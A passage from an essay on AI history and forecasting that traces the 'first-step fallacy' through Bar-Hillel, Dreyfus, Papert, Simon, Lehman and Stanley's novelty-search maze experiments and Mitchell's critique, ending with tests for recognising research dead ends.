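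Warren Weaver, an early champion of machine translation, had been more hopeful, suggesting that a machine could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel (1960) called this a "fateful fallacy", because a person's ability to do it does not show that a machine can. He was right that the neighbouring words are not enough by themselves. Today's language models can nevertheless use them to pick the right meaning of "pen", because training on trillions of words has given the models much of the encyclopedic knowledge they need. Weaver was right that a machine could do this, but nobody in 1960 could have built one by improving a mechanical dictionary.

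In October 1967 Bar-Hillel used chess to explain the fallacy he had identified to a conference. A computer that plays the first six or seven moves well, he said, will not necessarily play the rest of the game well. But the day before, Seymour Papert of MIT had told the same audience that his colleague Richard Greenblatt had a program as good as a talented player with two years' experience. So Bar-Hillel added that he seemed to have been wrong, and was glad to hear it.

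Later Bar-Hillel went to MIT and played the program. Forbes relates that it made good textbook moves within a second or so. On the tenth move Bar-Hillel deliberately played something no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half, then blundered so badly that he was sure to win. The same program beat Dreyfus, to Papert's delight. It could beat a weak amateur but still had a serious gap, which Bar-Hillel found by leaving the positions its programmer had prepared for.

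In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus found the same fallacy in work on newer programs, including STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's attempt to make a computer solve algebra problems written in English. STUDENT looked for words such as "times" and "equals" and tried to turn the rest into equations. Dreyfus pointed out that it would read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Bobrow was careful in his claims about what the program understood, but he still called it a first step towards communicating with computers in natural language. Dreyfus reported that no better theory of meaning had followed.

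Dreyfus returned to the subject in 2012 and traced the same mistake through half a century of research. His examples included the rule-based programs of the 1960s, later attempts to give computers common sense, Rodney Brooks's attempt to move from insect-like robots to a humanoid, and people's expectation that computers would bring them eternal life. He still saw no reason to think that anybody was making progress towards AI, though AlexNet, which started the boom in deep learning, appeared that same year. His examples are good, but a list of failures can't show how often a first step leads to the goal.

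### What Dreyfus thought computers lacked

Dreyfus's best positive reason for expecting a ceiling comes from chess. Newell and Simon recorded a player thinking aloud, and he began by saying that he noticed an undefended rook. He can hardly have found it by checking every piece and every possible defender, because Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves thought that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus concluded that things at the edge of the player's attention had drawn his eye to the right part of the board. He called this "zeroing in" and the step-by-step checking that followed "counting out".

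Computers could only count out possibilities, and in chess there are soon too many to check. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so three moves by each side can produce about 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, different sequences. A programmer can make the machine ignore unpromising moves, but must then define which moves are unpromising. Suppose the rule is to look wherever a piece is in danger. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, whether a capture would expose the king and who is attacking elsewhere on the board, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus thought that an adequate definition of danger would eventually be circular. A person avoids this problem by making the idea of danger only as precise as the move requires.

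Dreyfus named three abilities that he thought people had and digital computers did not. They can use information at the edge of attention, they can tell what is essential from what is not, and they can tolerate ambiguity. He then sorted intelligent activity by how far it depends on these abilities:

| Activity | Examples | What Dreyfus expected from digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, translating word by word | Success |
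| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, reading a typed page | Success |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, difficult theorems | A little success |
| Everyday activity | Riddles, ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns | None |

Dreyfus's argument directly challenges Armer's continuum of capability. If Dreyfus was right, researchers who did well at the activities in the top half of the table had learned nothing about those in the bottom half.

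### Between twenty and enormous

Seymour Papert replied to Dreyfus in January 1968 with a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert separates three claims that Dreyfus tended to treat as one: that machines have some limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay only slightly beyond what machines had already done.

Papert thought the claim that machines are limited in principle was either too vague to test or also true of people. He wrote that even if a more interesting limit existed, it would have no bearing on research until somebody could say where it was. Armer had made the same point.

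Papert complained that Dreyfus had based his case for stagnation almost entirely on old papers from anthologies. He also compared AI with aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, but the engineers then working on supersonic airliners could neither build one alone nor fly it. An outsider who expects each researcher to produce a cleverer machine will therefore see stagnation just when a field starts to mature. That can happen, but a field that really has stalled also produces many specialised papers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the AI research Dreyfus saw was maturing or had stalled.

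Papert's best argument is about how near the limit is. He accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as proof that a problem had no solution. For example, Dreyfus worried about how long a computer takes to find an item in a long list, as if it had to look at every item. If the list is in order, the computer can look at the middle item, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat, finding any one of a million items in about 20 steps. Dreyfus also ignored the size of the computer. Papert wrote that Dreyfus considered no number between "twenty" and "enormous", and asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

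Alex Bernstein's 1957 chess program, one of those Dreyfus had surveyed, examined about 2,800 positions in eight minutes, or roughly six a second. In 1997 Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second, some 34 million times as many. It beat the world champion by counting out moves on an enormous scale, with the help of good rules for discarding some of them, and without any cues at the edge of its attention to draw it to an interesting part of the board.

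Papert did not follow his own advice a year later, when he and Marvin Minsky made their wrong guess about neural networks with many layers. Dreyfus, who disagreed with Papert about almost everything else, also misjudged neural networks, the method behind today's AI. He passed over them in 1972 because the people working on them had "produced no interesting results".

### Simon's ten years

Dreyfus opened his paper with four predictions that Herbert Simon had made in 1957, each with a deadline of ten years:

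| Prediction for 1967 | A reasonable date for it | Years late |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov | 30 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture | 29 |
| A computer will write music that critics value highly | 1997, when an audience took a program's piece for Bach | 30 |
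| Most theories in psychology will be programs or statements about them | Not yet | |

The dates for music and mathematics are open to argument. David Cope's music program was imitating Bach, and the listeners who preferred its piece were an audience in Oregon rather than critics. The Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra, had been open since the 1930s. William McCune's program proved it by itself in about eight days, but few people outside the field had heard of it. Someone who insists on an unquestionably important theorem might choose the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 instead. That would make Simon's prediction 59 years late, and a mathematician still guided the work.

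In the 1960s some of Simon's colleagues thought machines were close to producing the theorem. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for finding a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, a proof he said the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. Dreyfus looked it up and found it credited to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the program, predicted in 1960 that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a theorem in number theory, came 63 years after that deadline.

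Simon was therefore wrong about the dates and, in three cases out of four, arguably right about what computers could do. A missed deadline mainly shows that the forecaster misjudged the amount of work. It becomes evidence of a limit only if people have done the missing work and still failed, and by 1967 nobody had tried chess with a computer even a thousand times as fast. Simon did not learn much from his early misses, though, and in 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

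Dreyfus was right that the deadlines would pass. After losing to Greenblatt's program, he protested that he had never said computers would not play chess, only that they could not play it yet. He had indeed written that no program could play even amateur chess. But he had also argued, wrongly, that the circular definition of danger would limit such programs in principle.

One of his suggestions about chess worked out well. He thought that a person who focused on the interesting part of the board and left the calculation of moves to a machine would be a formidable opponent. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters with computers of their own. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seldom helps.

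### Rules and learning

Much of Dreyfus's objection has held up against the programs he was looking at. Researchers in the 1960s tried to write down knowledge as facts and rules, but outside formal subjects this never grew into general intelligence. Minsky predicted in the late 1960s that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. A few years later, he told a reporter that it was among the hardest problems science had ever attempted.

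In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother argue that the reason was the programmers' assumption that every subject has a theory behind it. A child learns how water and sand behave by playing with them for years, and may end up with a skill that no set of rules describes. A neural network can similarly learn from examples without anyone stating a theory, so the old objection did not apply to it. Still, the brothers thought networks might be getting only "a deserved chance to fail".

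Dreyfus and Dreyfus doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do. Someone who sees 2, 4, 8 may continue with 16, by doubling, or with 14, by adding 2, then 4, then 6. Both answers fit, and people choose between them using a shared sense of what is natural. A network could learn its examples perfectly and then continue in a way that no person would. Its designer could prevent this by restricting which patterns it may learn, but the good sense would then be the designer's. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspected that a network would need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, to share our sense of what is appropriate.

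Language models have acquired much of that sense without a body. They are trained to predict the next word of human writing, which pushes them towards continuations that people find natural. Text may not be able to teach everything a body can, and robots still learn slowly. But language models run on digital computers, and Dreyfus put ordinary language in the bottom row of his table, where he expected nothing from such computers.

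Dreyfus correctly identified what the programs of the 1960s lacked, but he wrongly concluded that no program could have it. His own 1972 book makes it difficult to defend him by saying that a neural network is the "entirely different sort" of machine he had called for, and that the digital chip merely imitates it. There he explained that a digital computer can imitate any process that somebody can describe precisely, including the working of an analogue machine.

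### Lehman and Stanley's maze

The history of neural networks also shows how people can abandon the right approach because another one seems closer to the goal. By 1970 nearly everyone had stopped working on such networks. Dreyfus and Dreyfus explain that making a network tell horizontal lines from vertical ones took a huge amount of calculation, while rule-based programs were already proving theorems in logic. Anyone who thought theorem-proving was closer to intelligence would have backed the rule-based programs.

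Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two computer scientists, studied this kind of trap in experiments that they published in full in 2011. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In each generation the computer tested many robots, selected some and made slightly altered copies of them. Under one rule it favoured the robots that finished closest to the exit. Under the other it ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished somewhere new. It scored a robot's novelty as the average distance from its final position x to those of its k nearest neighbours, among both current robots and a record of earlier ones:

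novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

In a fairly easy maze, rewarding closeness worked but needed about three times as many trials as rewarding novelty. The harder maze had dead ends that came close to the exit, while the correct route first led away from it. Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on this maze, with up to 250,000 robots in a run:

| How the computer selected robots | Runs that solved the hard maze |
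|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 39 of 40 |

Selecting robots by their closeness to the exit did no better than chance because it kept rewarding those that stopped in a dead end. A robot that set off along the correct route finished further from the exit, so the computer usually discarded it. The search for novelty stopped rewarding robots for ending up in a dead end once others had been there.

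Searching for novelty does not always work. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the maze's outer wall, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, both methods failed in at least 95 of 100 runs. Novelty had worked so well in the closed maze because the walls limited where a robot could finish. Lehman and Stanley had also chosen to measure novelty only by a robot's final position. In a real research field there are endless new things to try, most of them useless, and somebody has to decide which differences matter.

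The experiment is still a good reason to be careful about choosing intermediate goals by how much they resemble the final one. Suppose a patron in the 1890s had paid inventors by the distance their machines flew. Langley's steam-driven model flew more than 3,000 feet in 1896. Seven years later, the Wrights' longest flight on their first day with an engine covered 852 feet. The patron would have backed Langley throughout. But the Wrights' 1902 glider, which had no engine, gave them the control that a powered machine would need. Such a goal is useful because the next stage depends on it, even if reaching it doesn't improve the measured result.

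### Mitchell on narrow and general intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, updated the first-step fallacy in 2021. She listed four mistakes that make people too optimistic about AI, beginning with the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution. IBM had described Watson, its quiz-playing system, as a first step into a new era of computing, and others had called OpenAI's GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell thought they had overlooked the obstacle of common sense.

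Deep Blue supports her argument well. It could only play chess, and later AI researchers used little of it. Watson won Jeopardy! in 2011, but IBM struggled to make it useful in medicine and sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

GPT-3's early success, by contrast, did lead to much further progress. Developers kept its basic method, a large network that learns to predict text, and added more computing power and other kinds of training. Five years after Mitchell's article, models of this type can pass for people in short conversations, write software and help to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. A single model can do all of these, whereas Deep Blue could play only chess.

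That does not show that progress will lead to general intelligence, and the leading models of 2026 still failed Epoch AI's test of office work. Mitchell could argue that a system that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis but fails at office work is strong evidence against a single continuum, and Armer would have agreed with her. But her argument is weaker than it was in 2021, because she was warning about narrow systems, and the best systems have since become broader as well as more skilled.

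### How to recognise a dead end

Flattening gains are the most obvious warning, but people often declare a plateau too early. In December 1965, Dreyfus announced that chess programs had stalled, and Greenblatt's program beat him less than two years later. Only a handful of people had been writing such programs, on slow machines, so a few poor years meant little. Flat results are a much stronger warning when effort and computing power have grown many times over in the meantime. By that standard, METR's time horizons showed no sign of leveling off in November 2026, though such a trend can hide a plateau.

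It is often quicker to check whether a success transfers to similar tasks. Bar-Hillel needed only one unusual move to find the gap in Greenblatt's program, and a single phrase about going to the movies was enough to show STUDENT's limits. Building larger copies of Simon Newcomb's insect-sized flyer would have been a similar test. For language models, it is useful to compare tasks that developers train them on with tasks that they don't. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Progress sped up mainly on work that a computer can check, but models also improved at tasks that need judgement.

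The strongest sign that steady progress won't reach a goal is a known missing ingredient. In a furnace at 1,500 degrees Celsius, heat gives an atom about a fifth of an electronvolt of energy. Turning lead into gold by knocking three protons out of the nucleus one by one takes something like 20 million electronvolts. An alchemist would have needed about a hundred million times more energy per atom, which no better furnace could have supplied. Physicists at CERN reported in 2025 that several years of collisions in a particle accelerator had turned lead into about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold. Wings have an equally clear limit in Brooks's comparison with the Moon, because they don't work in the vacuum of space.

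Dreyfus also named the ingredients he thought were missing, but he had no measurement or proof that a digital computer could not supply them. Sceptics about today's language models need the same kind of evidence. One of their better candidates for a missing ingredient is learning on the job, since a model's weights usually stay fixed after training and it has to carry lessons forward as written notes. Most skilled work depends on such learning, and an employer can test for it by giving an agent the same job for three months and comparing its work in the last week with its work in the first.
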